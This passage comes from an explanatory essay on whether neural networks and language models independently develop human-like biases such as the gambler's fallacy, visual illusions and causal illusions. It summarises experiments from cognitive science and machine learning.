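Sun and colleagues compared the network with people using data from a radio experiment in which 20,099 participants each tried to produce five random binary symbols. An earlier model by Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumes that people choose each symbol to keep heads and tails in balance, and a number λ sets how hard they try. The second symbol differs from the first with probability 1/(1 + 2^−λ), which is one half when λ is 0. The network's ratio of 0.7 implies a λ of about 0.51. Sun and colleagues added a tendency to balance repetitions against alternations, because the original model wrongly predicted that people would often produce HTHTH. With this addition, the λ that best fitted the human data was also 0.51, and the model accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people produced each sequence.

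The match is striking, but it concerns one number and depends on the added tendency. In the original model the best value was about 0.60, which implies that people switch 60% of the time instead of 59%. The network only supplied a setting for a separate model, which already assumed that people try to balance their choices. It did not produce five-symbol sequences itself.

### The eight-unit version

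In *A Minimal Neural Network Model of The Gambler's Fallacy*, Sun and Wang (2017) reduced the network to eight units to find out where the bias comes from. Two units represent the current flip and two represent the previous one. The other four are detectors for HH, HT, TH and TT. No detector has an advantage at the start. The HH detector, for example, begins with a weight of 0.7 from "the previous flip was heads" and 0.3 from "the previous flip was tails".

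After training on a fair coin, the detectors responded more strongly to alternations than to repetitions. The HH detector's weight from a previous tail overtook its weight from a previous head, and after about 200 flips it had become a second TH detector. The TT detector likewise became a second HT detector, while the TH detector kept its role.

In a series of fair coin flips, the odds are 3 to 1 that TH appears before HH. After any tail, the next head completes a TH, so HH can appear first only if the first two flips are both heads. The odds are also 3 to 1 that HT appears before TT.

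Sun and Wang also found that the bias disappeared in a network with only HH and TH detectors, and in one that received no information about the previous flip. They conclude that the bias requires both memory of the past and competition among at least four kinds of detector. The network also has a mechanism that stops any unit from firing too much or too little, which they think makes the competition stronger when there are few units. In the small network, the bias disappeared at a switching rate of 1/3, where HH and HT have equal waiting times, instead of at 3/7.

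The alternation bias arose without any human examples, but it depended on particular features of the network, so other learners exposed to coin flips might not develop it.

### What happens when the learner has to predict the next flip?

In a university news article by Snider (2015), Sun described the units in the larger network as behaving like gamblers, more likely to predict tails after heads than another head. But the published figure of 0.59 comes from counting detectors and does not directly measure the probability the network would give to tails. A network can devote more units to alternations and still give each outcome a probability of one half, if whatever reads those units weights them to compensate.

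Training that rewards accurate probabilities would push the learner to give tails a probability of one half after a head. By Kharratzadeh and Shultz's result, a network that minimises squared error should settle on this value, since tails follow heads half the time. Sensitivity to waiting times would not reduce this error. Giving tails a probability of 0.59 after a head would raise the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.258. This increase is small but consistent, so training on enough flips should eliminate the bias.

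A learner that only has to name the next outcome will be right half the time whether it always says tails after heads, always says heads or picks at random. Because alternating doesn't lower its score, a bias toward alternation that arose for some other reason could survive any amount of practice.

*Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* describes networks with only 11 units that make nearly optimal predictions in random and changing environments. These networks use gates, which control how much of the past each unit keeps. Small size therefore doesn't fully explain the bias in the eight-unit network, and a better learner would probably not have it.

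### Bayesians who are unsure about the coin

The philosopher Dorst, in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, offers an account in which the bias does affect predictions. In his example, a Prius or a Jeep gets the best parking spot each morning, with a 50% chance each, and an office worker named Baylee bets on which it will be. She knows that each car wins half the time in the long run, but she isn't sure whether the days are independent. She considers three hypotheses:

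- Switchy: after a streak, a switch is more likely than not.
- Steady: each day is like the flip of a fair coin.
- Sticky: after a streak, a switch is less likely than not.

She starts with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. After ten days with five switches and four continuations, her probabilities in Dorst's simulations average 20.2% for Switchy, 70.4% for Steady and 9.3% for Sticky. Suppose the Jeep has won the last two days, and the hypotheses give a switch a 70%, 50% and 30% chance respectively. Her probability of a switch is then

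0.202 × 0.7 + 0.704 × 0.5 + 0.093 × 0.3 ≈ 0.52.

She thinks Steady is by far the likeliest hypothesis, and still expects a switch slightly more than a continuation.

Dorst finds the same tendency on average, which is stronger evidence than one such sequence. After 50 outcomes from a Steady process, his simulated Bayesians assign average probabilities of 83% to Steady, 14% to Switchy and 3% to Sticky. Their average probability of a switch is 51.4%. Sticky is easier to rule out because fair coins produce data that look more like Switchy's than Sticky's.

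A simplified version helps explain why. Suppose the hypotheses differ only after a streak of two or more identical outcomes, when a switch has a 70% chance under Switchy and a 30% chance under Sticky. Of the 16 possible sequences of four flips, six favour Switchy, four favour Sticky and six favour neither. A switch after a streak is evidence for Switchy, and it ends the streak, so the next flip cannot cancel that evidence. A continuation is evidence for Sticky, but it extends the streak, so the next flip can cancel it. If the 70% and 30% chances applied after every outcome, the hypotheses would be symmetrical and equally many sequences would favour each.

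The bias therefore comes from what the Bayesian thinks possible before seeing any data. Someone certain that the coin was fair would never show this bias, and someone with the wrong hypotheses might show a different bias. Under Dorst's hypotheses, the bias shrinks with more data because the probability the Bayesian gives to Steady approaches 100%. But *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* adds that with limited memory the bias persists however much data there is. For example, a Bayesian who always started afresh with only the latest 50 outcomes would stay at an average of 51.4%.

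A learner with a perfect memory and thousands of flips would do better, but even a more powerful learner could not if it had only 50 flips and good reason to take all three hypotheses seriously. If a quarter of the processes it encountered really were Switchy and a quarter Sticky, its forecasts would be correct on average across all of them. The extra 1.4 points appear only when an experimenter looks at the Steady cases alone. The shrunken test scores in the previous section followed the same pattern.

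| Account | Where alternation enters | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Short stretches | Recording only whether a pattern appeared | Counting every occurrence, or much longer stretches |
| Streak selection | Giving each short sequence equal weight | Pooling the flips, or much longer sequences |
| Sun and colleagues; Sun and Wang | Competition among units that detect patterns | Fewer kinds of detector, no input from the past, or an output trained to give accurate probabilities |
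| Dorst | Uncertainty about whether flips are independent | More data with enough memory, or knowledge that the coin is fair |

### Do people believe it, or only bet on it?

Dorst's account also predicts that people will expect a switch after a short streak but a continuation after a long one, because a long streak is evidence for Sticky. He notes that people do show this pattern. The Monte Carlo gamblers are harder to explain because they kept betting on red after 15 blacks, but they may have been nearly certain that a casino's wheel could not be sticky.

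A more direct test is to ask people for probabilities. *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy* (Xiang, Dorst and Gershman, 2025) reports five experiments with 750 people in total. Each participant saw 18 sequences of coloured balls, according to a summary in *Replication Report* (van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, 2026). Participants showed a clear gambler's fallacy when they named the next colour, but the researchers found no robust fallacy when participants stated the probability of each colour and the sequences were truly independent.

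This result fits the earlier point about scoring. With even odds, guessing the colour that has not appeared recently does not lower the expected score, so people may do it without believing that colour is more likely. The result is a problem for any theory that attributes the fallacy to people's beliefs about the probabilities, including Dorst's, although an effect as small as 1.4 points would be hard to detect. However, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, a preprint that reanalyses the same data, reports the fallacy in the probability judgments too.

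### Coin flips from language models

Language models have also shown alternation bias. In 2023 Bigelow and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 model asked to simulate coin flips avoided long runs. In 2024 Van Koevering and Kleinberg reported in *How Random is Random?* that GPT-4 and Llama 3 reproduced nearly every human bias tested in random binary sequences, and often exaggerated it. The older GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly. These models are several generations old, so the results provide little evidence about how current systems behave.

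Copying from human text explains such findings at least as well as the idea that machines develop the gambler's fallacy on their own. Language models learn from text that includes coin flips made up by people, who switch between heads and tails about 59% of the time. A model that predicts such text accurately should also switch about 59% of the time.

The kind of uncertainty Dorst describes could also lead a language model to predict alternation. The model is given a list of outcomes without being told whether they came from a coin, a person or some process with a memory. If its training data contained all of these, the best forecast would average over them, and could lean towards a switch even if no person had ever made up a random sequence. Later tuning could add to the bias if human raters prefer sequences that look random to them.

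The size of the bias also doesn't show whether a model copied it from people or developed it independently, because the size depends on how the software picks each word. Most systems have a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, a model that gives a switch a 59% chance will switch about 67% of the time, and as T approaches zero, it will always switch. At T = 0.1, a 51.4% chance of switching, the average in Dorst's simulations, becomes about 64%. A weak bias that arose independently could therefore look stronger than the human one, and so could a copied bias.

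Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, where the developer makes them available. These would show how strongly the model expects a switch, but not why. Finer details of the pattern may not reveal the cause either. A model that expected a switch after two heads and a continuation after ten would match Dorst's prediction, but people show the same pattern, so the model could have learned it from them. Comparing models trained with and without human-made sequences, as in the tests for copying described earlier, would be much more informative.

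## Do networks trained on images see the illusions that people see?

Human mistakes are hard to remove from text, but photographs contain few of them. A photograph of a church records how much light reached the camera from each point, not that a grey stone looks paler beside a dark doorway than beside a white wall. If a network trained only on photographs responds to illusions as people do, it probably did not learn to do so from people's descriptions of them.

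The separation isn't perfect, because people choose what to photograph and often edit the result, and many image generators also learn from captions. Large internet collections probably also include some famous illusion figures. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from networks trained on narrow sets of pictures, such as churches or bedrooms.

### Two illusions as best guesses

In simultaneous brightness contrast, two identical grey patches look different because one has a dark background and the other a light one. The patch on the dark background looks lighter. One explanation starts from the fact that the light coming from a surface depends on two things:

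light reaching the eye = illumination × share of light the surface reflects.

The eye receives only the product of illumination and reflectance, so the visual system has to estimate each from the surroundings. Suppose a patch sends 30 units of light to the eye, and surfaces reflect 40% of the light on average. If the surroundings send 40 units, the illumination is probably about 100, so the patch reflects about 30%. If they send only 20 units, the illumination is probably about 50, so the same patch reflects about 60%. This is a sensible guess in a real scene, where dark surroundings are often in shadow, but it is wrong for a printed figure, where the background is dark ink under the same light as the patch.

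In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly say that judging brightness by context keeps perception stable when the lighting changes. But they trace some brightness illusions to the retina, which exaggerates contrast at edges, so best guesses about lighting may not be the whole explanation.

There is a more exact explanation for one motion illusion, in which a moving pattern looks slower when its contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, modelled an observer who estimates speed from noisy measurements and assumes that slow motions are more common than fast ones. If the assumed speeds follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best estimate follows the same formula as the shrunken test scores. Suppose a pattern moves at 10 degrees of visual angle per second. At high contrast, the variance of the noise might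 be a ninth of the variance of the assumed speeds, which gives an average estimate of 9. At low contrast, the two variances might be equal, which gives 5. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, explain that a weak signal is less reliable, so the observer's prior assumption about speed contributes more to the estimate.

Weiss and colleagues found that this kind of observer could account for a wide variety of motion illusions. But they assumed the preference for slow speeds, and their model's fit to human judgments is only indirect evidence that the preference reflects how things move in the world.

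Better cameras should affect the two illusions differently. A machine whose camera is less noisy than the eye needs to rely less on a prior, so it should underestimate speed by less. But even a perfect camera can't measure, from a single patch, how much of the patch's light is due to the lamp. A machine has to estimate the lamp's contribution only if its task depends on the surface. It can read the total amount of light coming from the patch directly from the pixels.

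### Inside networks that remove noise

Many image generators are denoising networks, which learn to recover pictures after researchers add random noise to them. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) examined whether six of these networks respond to illusions internally. Three worked directly on pixels and had learned from pictures of churches, bedrooms or celebrity faces. The other three were another face generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, a transformer, the kind of network also used in language models. Ranka and Chopra compared the six networks with classifiers, which learn to label pictures.

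The main test used 35 colour illusions. Each contained two regions of the same colour that look different to people because of what surrounds them, and each had a control version on a plain white background. The researchers added a little noise, passed each picture through the network once, recorded the activity of every layer and compared it between the two regions. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, which is the average difference across pictures divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

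In the church network, the effect was concentrated in the middle, where the network compresses the picture most. It reached 0.66 in one of three layers the researchers picked in advance. In those three layers, the illusions produced differences 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the control pictures.

A difference in activity shows that the surroundings affect the network's activity, but not that one patch "looks" lighter to it. The rectangles marking the regions also included some of the background, which could explain part of the difference. A comparison with FLODOG, a computer model that predicts how bright each point in a picture looks to people, is more informative. On grey pictures, the rank correlation between FLODOG's predictions and the church network's activity reached 0.78 for simultaneous brightness contrast and 0.70 for the Hermann grid, in which people see grey smudges where white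 lines cross. These are the best results from a search over many layers and noise levels, so they probably overstate the match. Across the 35 colour pictures the correlation was about zero, but FLODOG does not cover colour contrast.

Ranka and Chopra conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture. The table gives the largest effect they found in any layer of each network.

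| Network | Training | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Five denoising networks, not transformers | Remove noise | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| DiT-XL/2, a transformer | Remove noise | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 and VGG-19, not transformers | Label pictures | 0.49 and 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, transformers | Label pictures | 0.29 and 0.21 |
| Five copies of DiT-XL/2 | None | 0.10 to 0.74 |

The transformers are the best comparison, because DiT-XL/2 and the two ViT networks process pictures in much the same way but have different objectives. However, one untrained copy of DiT-XL/2 showed a larger effect than the trained network. When the researchers gave the church network and ResNet-50 pictures without added noise, the gap between them almost disappeared (0.47 against 0.44). The objective probably matters, but how much is uncertain, given 35 pictures and this much variation between untrained copies.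 Ranka and Chopra acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

They also tested whether the illusion-sensitive parts of the church network affect later processing. They switched off the 140 channels, out of 512 in one layer, that responded most differently to the two regions. This reduced the difference in the next layer by 43.8%, compared with 4.7% for random sets of 140 channels. Because they had chosen the channels using the same pictures, they repeated the test on pictures they hadn't used to choose the channels. The typical reduction was 21.8% when they held out one picture at a time and 8.7% when they held out a fifth of the pictures. The effect seems real but much smaller than 43.8%.

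None of this visibly changed the networks' output. When Ranka and Chopra copied activity from an illusion into the processing of its control picture, the output pixels did not change measurably in any of the four networks they tested. One version of this test could hardly have detected a change, because even an artificial brightness signal had no effect on the pixels. But training should make the output accurate, since a denoising network has to recover the original picture and making a grey patch too light would increase its error. As with the coin-flip network, a system can have an internal bias that training keeps out of its answers.

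The illusion sometimes appears in a network's output too. Ranka and Chopra cite earlier work by Gomez-Villa and colleagues, in which networks trained to restore noisy or blurred photographs shifted brightness and colour in the restored pictures much as human vision does. This could happen because the network relies more on the surroundings when a patch is badly degraded.

### Pulled towards the common, pushed away from it

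When an image of a tilted line is poor, people tend to judge the line as closer to horizontal or vertical, the most common orientations in natural scenes, than it is. When the uncertainty comes from noise in their own processing, for example after a delay that taxes memory, they tend to judge it as further from those orientations than it is. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, produced both biases in one network.

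The network trained on 20,000 small images of blurred stripes with varying amounts of noise. Most stripes were near horizontal or vertical, but the network was given no explicit information about which orientations were common. One part of the network compressed each image into a code of five numbers, and a second generated images from such codes. A third part learned to distinguish real images and their codes from generated images and their codes, while the first two learned to make these pairs indistinguishable.

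Attraction has the same explanation here as it did for speed. A very noisy image could show stripes at many orientations, and near-vertical ones are more likely because they are common.

Repulsion comes from how the network represents orientation. It learned to give common orientations more room in its code, which lets it distinguish them more finely. Suppose that each degree within 10 degrees of vertical takes up two units of code, and each degree beyond that takes up one. Stripes tilted by 10 degrees then have a code of 20. If internal noise lowers the code by 10 units, the network reads the tilt as 5 degrees. If noise raises it by 10 units, the network reads 20 degrees. These two readings average 12.5 degrees, which is further from vertical than the true tilt. A prior that favours vertical does not cancel this, because common orientations are spread over more of the code, so every stretch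 of it is used about equally often.

When Jeon and colleagues added more noise to the code, the repulsion grew, as this explanation predicts. The result is good evidence that a learner can acquire both biases from a skewed set of examples, but weaker evidence that it would acquire them from photographs. The researchers chose how common each orientation was and added the internal noise after training. They also trained the network to spread its codes evenly over a fixed range, which probably encouraged it to give common orientations more of that range. They compared the network with people only qualitatively.

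Repulsion may also require limited capacity. Jeon and colleagues describe an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues in which a simpler network, without a tight bottleneck, at first represented common features more precisely than rare ones but stopped doing so as training continued. A large network that can store every orientation precisely might therefore show little repulsion.

### Upside-down faces and misplaced shadows

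In the Thatcher illusion, a face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque, but most people hardly notice the change when the whole picture is turned over. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 image and video generators on 140 faces, each shown upright and upside down. The study measured how much flipping the eyes and mouth increased a network's error in removing noise from the picture, as a sign of how implausible the picture was to the network. People rated the naturalness of the same pictures.

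The change made upright faces 2.73 units less natural to people, and upside-down faces only 1.09. On the same scale, the typical figures for the five generators that best matched people were 2.44 and 0.91. The pattern also appeared in generators trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that doesn't focus on faces. Photographs contain far more upright faces than upside-down ones, so a learner has little chance to learn what an upside-down face should look like. If that is the cause, the pattern is a small-sample error, and training on more upside-down faces should reduce it.

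Fukiage also altered shadows and reflections in 3D scenes. People and generators both reacted strongly to a wrongly turned shadow under a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way the shadow should point. Both reacted less strongly when the object had no such landmarks. People also reacted strongly to small errors in the colour of a reflection, but the generators reacted only weakly. Larger generators were more sensitive to altered reflections, but their responses were no closer to people's judgements of which ones looked wrong.

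### Illusions that most networks miss

The Rotating Snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn, especially when the viewer's eyes move. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, showed it to ten networks and other models that estimate motion in video. To imitate a person looking at the picture, they made short clips in which it stayed still, appeared suddenly or jumped slightly, as it would during an eye movement. They scored each model's estimate against the smooth rotation that people report, from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction).

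Most models scored close to zero, although nearly all detected real rotation. Only Dual, a network modelled on the human motion system, showed part of the illusion. It did so mainly for grey and blue-yellow rings and small jumps, and even then the rotation was patchy. With red-green rings it often estimated rotation in the wrong direction, whereas people see the rings turn the same way in all three colour schemes.

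Rosario and colleagues then retrained two of the other networks on the same videos as Dual, but both still matched people much less well. Removing either of Dual's two motion pathways weakened the illusion substantially, and so did removing certain kinds of video from its training. Architecture therefore matters a great deal for this illusion, and a network doesn't acquire it just by learning to estimate motion accurately. This is to be expected, because the illusion depends on peripheral vision and eye movements. Most of these models were not built to handle those, and a network that receives identical frames is correct to report no motion.

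However, Rosario and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Watanabe and colleagues in which networks trained for prediction did reproduce illusory motion. Results also vary between motion illusions. In the newer tests, two of the networks separated the centre of the Ouchi pattern from its surround, roughly as people do, but none of the networks tested on the "central drift" illusion produced its slow rotation.

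Networks also make visual errors that people do not, so learning from pictures of the same world has not made their vision humanlike in general. Yang and colleagues point out that vision networks are sensitive to individual pixels, which means tiny changes to an image can mislead a network without misleading a person.

### When the model has read about the illusion

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need separate treatment because their training text includes many explanations of famous illusions. A model that answers "the circles are the same size, but the left one looks bigger" might be repeating one of these explanations.

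Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this by altering ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. Ullman drew one line much longer than the other, so they really were unequal. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini still treated most of the altered figures as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion. They also reported illusions in some very simple control pictures. A person might make the same mistake at a glance, but would notice it on a closer look.

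Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, compared models with people more exactly. They asked the models and 52 people separate questions about how each figure really was and how it appeared. Their fake illusions kept the misleading surroundings but contained a real difference. The table shows how often both answers were right. For the models, the last two rows include only figures whose genuine version they had answered correctly.

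| Pictures | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75% | 61% | 63% |
| Fake illusions | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake illusions without the misleading surroundings | 52% | 12% | 100% |

Tested only on genuine illusions, GPT-4o would have seemed to understand them better than people do. On the fake ones, both models usually answered that the figures appeared different but were really the same, which is the textbook answer for the original illusions. GPT-4o did much better when the surroundings were removed, so it probably made many of its errors because it recognized the famous figure. Claude 3.5 did badly with or without the surroundings, and may simply have tended to answer "the same".

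Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended thinking before the answer. He drew new versions of 25 illusions. Each had a reversed version, in which the misleading parts favoured the opposite answer or took another form, and a control without those parts. He asked about each picture in eight ways. One question was neutral, one warned the model not to be fooled, and one asked for the physical fact. Three others told the model that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called. The last two stated either a false answer or the true one before asking how the picture looked. The models gave 460,800 answers in all.

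When asked for the physical fact, Haiku without thinking gave the illusory answer 13% of the time, and the other three settings gave it at most 3% of the time. Illusory answers were common when the four settings were asked how the picture looked, at 71% to 89% even after they had been told the truth.

A model whose only bias was toward the word "top" would choose the illusory side half the time once the figures were reversed. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side, compared with 55% for Haiku without thinking. By Watanabe's criteria, the picture's content affected the answers for 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with thinking, but only 6 for Haiku without thinking.

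The models' answers still depended partly on recognising the illusions. In the Kanizsa figure, discs with missing wedges suggest a triangle that is not there. When Watanabe turned the wedges outward, which destroys the effect for people, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. They also gave the illusory answer to the controls for the Fraser spiral and two motion illusions. On the Rotating Snakes, Haiku named the same direction regardless of the picture. When asked the neutral question, Sonnet with thinking gave the direction predicted by the order of light and dark in 99% of its answers. Most of the specialised motion models failed on this illusion.

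That success may come more from what the models have read about illusions than from how they see. Reversing a figure rules out a fixed answer for each famous illusion, but a model could still have learned a rule, such as that a circle ringed by small circles looks larger, and applied it correctly to a new drawing. The models kept their answers after being told the truth, but this is weak evidence because they were still asked how the picture looked, and people would keep naming the illusory side too. Watanabe says he cannot tell from his data whether the models have a humanlike visual effect or know how people describe these figures. He also tested only two models, both from one developer, and no people.

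His results also do not show that newer models have overcome the problem Ullman found. Sonnet detected real differences of 10% almost perfectly, but only in pictures without the misleading parts. The fake illusions used by Ullman and by Shinozaki and colleagues had both a real difference and misleading surroundings.

A harder test would measure the strength of an illusion as well as its direction. Watanabe's drawing program can vary the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer arrowheads, so researchers could measure how much the lines must differ in length at each setting before people see them as equal, and then repeat the test on a model. A model that had learned only the general rule would be unlikely to match those amounts. An even better test would use an illusion that nobody had yet described in writing.

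## Do machines see causes where there are none?

A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when the evidence shows no such connection, like the belief that walking under a ladder brings bad luck. Psychologists study these illusions by comparing people's judgments with a quantity called contingency:

contingency = P(outcome with the supposed cause) − P(outcome without it).

Suppose 30 of 40 patients who take a remedy recover, and so do 15 of 20 who don't take it. Both recovery rates are 75%, so the contingency is zero and the records are no evidence that the remedy works. But 30 patients took it and recovered, and those coincidences are easy to notice and remember.

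Even someone who paid attention to all 60 patients could go wrong by counting cases for and against the remedy. The 30 who took it and recovered seem to support it, as do the 5 who did neither. The 10 who took it and stayed ill count against it, as do the 15 who recovered without it. That makes 35 to 25 in favour of a useless remedy. If a share p of N patients take the remedy and a share q recover in both groups, the difference between the two counts is

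N(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The count makes the remedy look effective whenever most patients take it and most recover. The difference also grows with the number of records, which makes the mistake look better supported.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how people usually do this task. Participants see 20 to 100 cases one at a time, then rate the cause from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective). Their ratings vary with the contingency, but people often see a causal link even when the contingency is zero. A 2015 review by Matute and colleagues reports that this illusion is stronger when the outcome is common and when the supposed cause is common, which roughly fits the formula.

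A learner can also acquire the illusion without miscounting. In 1972 the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed a simple rule for learning from prediction errors. In the remedy example, the rule predicts recovery by adding a background weight, which applies to every patient, and a remedy weight, which applies only to those who take it. Both weights start at zero, and after each patient the rule adds 5% of the prediction error to each weight that applied. The early predictions are too low for everyone, so recoveries that would have happened anyway raise the remedy's weight as well as the background weight. The remedy's average weight peaks at about 26 percentage points after 34 patients, then falls to about 23 points after 60 and below one point after 600. A machine could therefore develop this illusion without any human examples, and would lose it with enough data.

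### Language models and useless medicines

Carro and colleagues gave the task to three language models, GPT-4o-Mini, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, each a zero-contingency list of 20 to 100 patients. In the one scenario they print, 13 of the 26 treated patients recover, as do 3 of the 6 untreated ones. The treatments were established drugs, alternative medicine, invented drugs or placeholders such as "Medicine Y". Each model had to play a doctor or medical researcher and answer with only a number from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "quite effective".

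| Model | Average rating, 2025 | Ratings of zero, 2025 | Ratings of zero, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% | 28.5% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the models have not reliably learned to use contingency when judging causes. They think this supports the view that language models repeat causal language without understanding it.

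The results show that the models answered badly, but they are weak evidence about why. The models could not write out any working, and they may avoid the ends of a scale. No scenario included an effective drug, so it is unclear whether the models would have rated one higher. A model might also have reported something like the recovery rate among treated patients, which researchers could test by varying that rate while keeping the contingency at zero. Outside knowledge doesn't explain the results. It makes a rating above zero reasonable for paracetamol and fever, because there is good evidence that the drug works, but the models gave slightly higher ratings to the invented and unnamed treatments.

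The last column of the table comes from an earlier version of the study, published under the same title by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024). They ran each scenario once, whereas the 2025 version repeats it ten times. They also included two other tasks. In one, the models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations. When the models played a journalist, 17.5% of Claude's headlines, 28.9% of Gemini's and 35.4% of GPT-4o-Mini's claimed or suggested a causal link. An earlier study had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. In the other task, the models read testimonies about superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, but in these testimonies the bad luck came before its supposed cause. The models still gave the superstition's prediction average probabilities of 14% to 57%.

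The 2024 version reported that the medical ratings resembled human ones. The 2025 version, which had no human participants of its own, drops the two other tasks. It also drops the comparison with human ratings, because the human experiments used different methods.

In both versions, the researchers expected language models to pick up biases that appear in text, but not those that people acquire only through experience. Medical writing discusses treatments that work far more than treatments with no effect, and a model could have learned from it to expect a positive answer. The medical result may therefore not be an error that arose independently, even though causal illusions usually come from experience.

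In other causal judgments, models do not follow the human pattern. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have a 50% chance of happening, and either one wets the lawn. Seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 2/3, but learning that the sprinkler was on should bring it back down to 1/2. People tend to lower their estimate too little. Most of the models did not share this bias, and they reasoned in a more rule-like way than people.

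### Does either cause suffice, or are both needed?

A learner can also be right that an object matters but wrong about what it can do alone. In the "blicket" task from developmental psychology, some objects, called blickets, can switch on a machine. Depending on the rule, this takes either any one blicket or two at once. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

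GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game in which language models chose which objects to put on the machine. The models reliably worked out the "either" rule but struggled with the "both" rule, even when the evidence for it was equally good or better. This happened across model families, sizes and prompt wordings, and performance fell further with more objects.

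GX-Chen and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment to compare the models with people. The models first saw evidence that hinted at one of the rules, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Most models favoured "either" even after hints of "both", much like the adults in the earlier experiment. Four-year-olds had followed the hints. The models also explored less under the "either" rule. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy and colleagues (2022) found that children explored about equally under the two rules, averaging 12.39 actions under "either" and 12.45 under "both".

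GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have inherited the preference from human text. That would explain why they resemble adults, who write most of it. But some of the preference could come from the evidence. Suppose a learner knows that exactly two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, "either" and "both", which makes 12 possibilities. The machine lights up with objects A and B on it. This result fits five of the six "either" possibilities (all but the pair C and D) and only one of the six "both" possibilities (the pair A and B). A learner that began with no preference should now think "either" is five times as likely as "both". The bias is in keeping this preference after seeing evidence for "both".

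Making the model consider more possibilities helped. It proposed a set of different hypotheses, gave them equal weight, and chose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. When it started with enough hypotheses, it did as well under the "both" rule as under the "either" rule. This suggests that the models could represent the "both" rule but gave it too little weight without help.

### Skinner's pigeons

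In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Most developed odd habits. One turned in circles between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner of the cage. Skinner thought that a bird repeated whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. This made the bird more likely to be doing it at the next feeding too, which strengthened the habit.

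In 1971 Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment and watched the birds more closely. Their pigeons did various things early in the interval, but nearly all of them pecked shortly before the food came. If coincidences had shaped the habits, the birds should have been doing different things at that moment. More likely, pigeons peck when they expect food, whether or not they have learned that pecking brings it.

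Skinner's mechanism may therefore be wrong about pigeons, but it can work in a machine. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Suppose an agent has two buttons that do nothing, and a reward arrives half the time whichever one it presses. It presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average reward. There is a 50% chance that exactly one of the first two presses is followed by a reward. If that is the left button, the right button's average stays at 0 because the agent never presses it again. The left button's average drifts towards 0.5 but can never fall to 0, because it includes at least one reward. After a million presses, the contingency calculated from the agent's records is still about 0.5 in favour of the left button.

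More experience doesn't correct this error, because the agent has stopped collecting the evidence that would. Training for higher reward doesn't correct it either, because the error doesn't lower the agent's reward.

In 2022 Jin and colleagues had monkeys choose between pairs of images and rewarded them at random. The images had no order, but the monkeys' choices came to follow a consistent one. Simple reward learning might explain this. A learner that tracks the average reward for each image and picks the image with the higher average would do the same, because any set of different numbers can be ranked, even if the differences are due to luck. Monkeys that had previously learned sets with a real order might also have expected one here.

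### Superstition or a clock?

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) reports a machine superstition in a video game. The agent can pay 3 points to a green banker, who disappears and returns 5 points after 30 time steps. In all five training runs, the agent learned to pay the banker, run to a corner on the far side of the board, wait there, and run back when the banker returned. It would have earned more by waiting next to him. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to Skinner's pigeons, and assume that the agent once happened to be in the corner when the payment came and then kept going back.

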